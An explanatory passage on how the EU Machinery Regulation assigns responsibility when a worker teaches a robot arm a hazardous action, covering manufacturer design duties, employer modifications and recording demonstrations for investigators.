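Responsibility is harder to assign when a person taught the robot the dangerous behaviour. Suppose a worker teaches a robot arm to hand over a screwdriver, and the arm later stabs a colleague's palm with it. The worker gave the demonstration, the employer decided to use the arm this way, and the manufacturer supplied the teaching function.

The Machinery Regulation puts much of the burden on the manufacturer, who must prevent operators from making hazardous changes during a learning phase and ensure that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. Someone using a teaching function will predictably give a poor demonstration at some point. A warning in the manual would probably not be enough if the manufacturer could have designed the robot arm not to handle pointed objects or to keep their tips away from hands.

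The employer's position changes if the lesson is a substantial modification. Suppose the manufacturer designed the arm only for blunt parts, and the employer has it taught to hand over knives. This creates a hazard the manufacturer did not plan for. If safe use then requires a new protective device and a change to the safety control system, whoever made the modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new conformity assessment. If a worker taught the arm on the employer's instructions, that would presumably be the employer, although the Regulation does not address this case. People who modify their own machines for private use do not take on these duties.

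An investigator also has to find out what the worker taught the arm. The Regulation requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. It is unclear whether a demonstration counts as such a change when it is stored in memory and the policy's parameters stay fixed. A manufacturer that offers on-site teaching would therefore do well to record every lesson, including who gave it and which version of the policy was running. Without that record, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the demonstration was bad or the policy learned the wrong thing from a good one.
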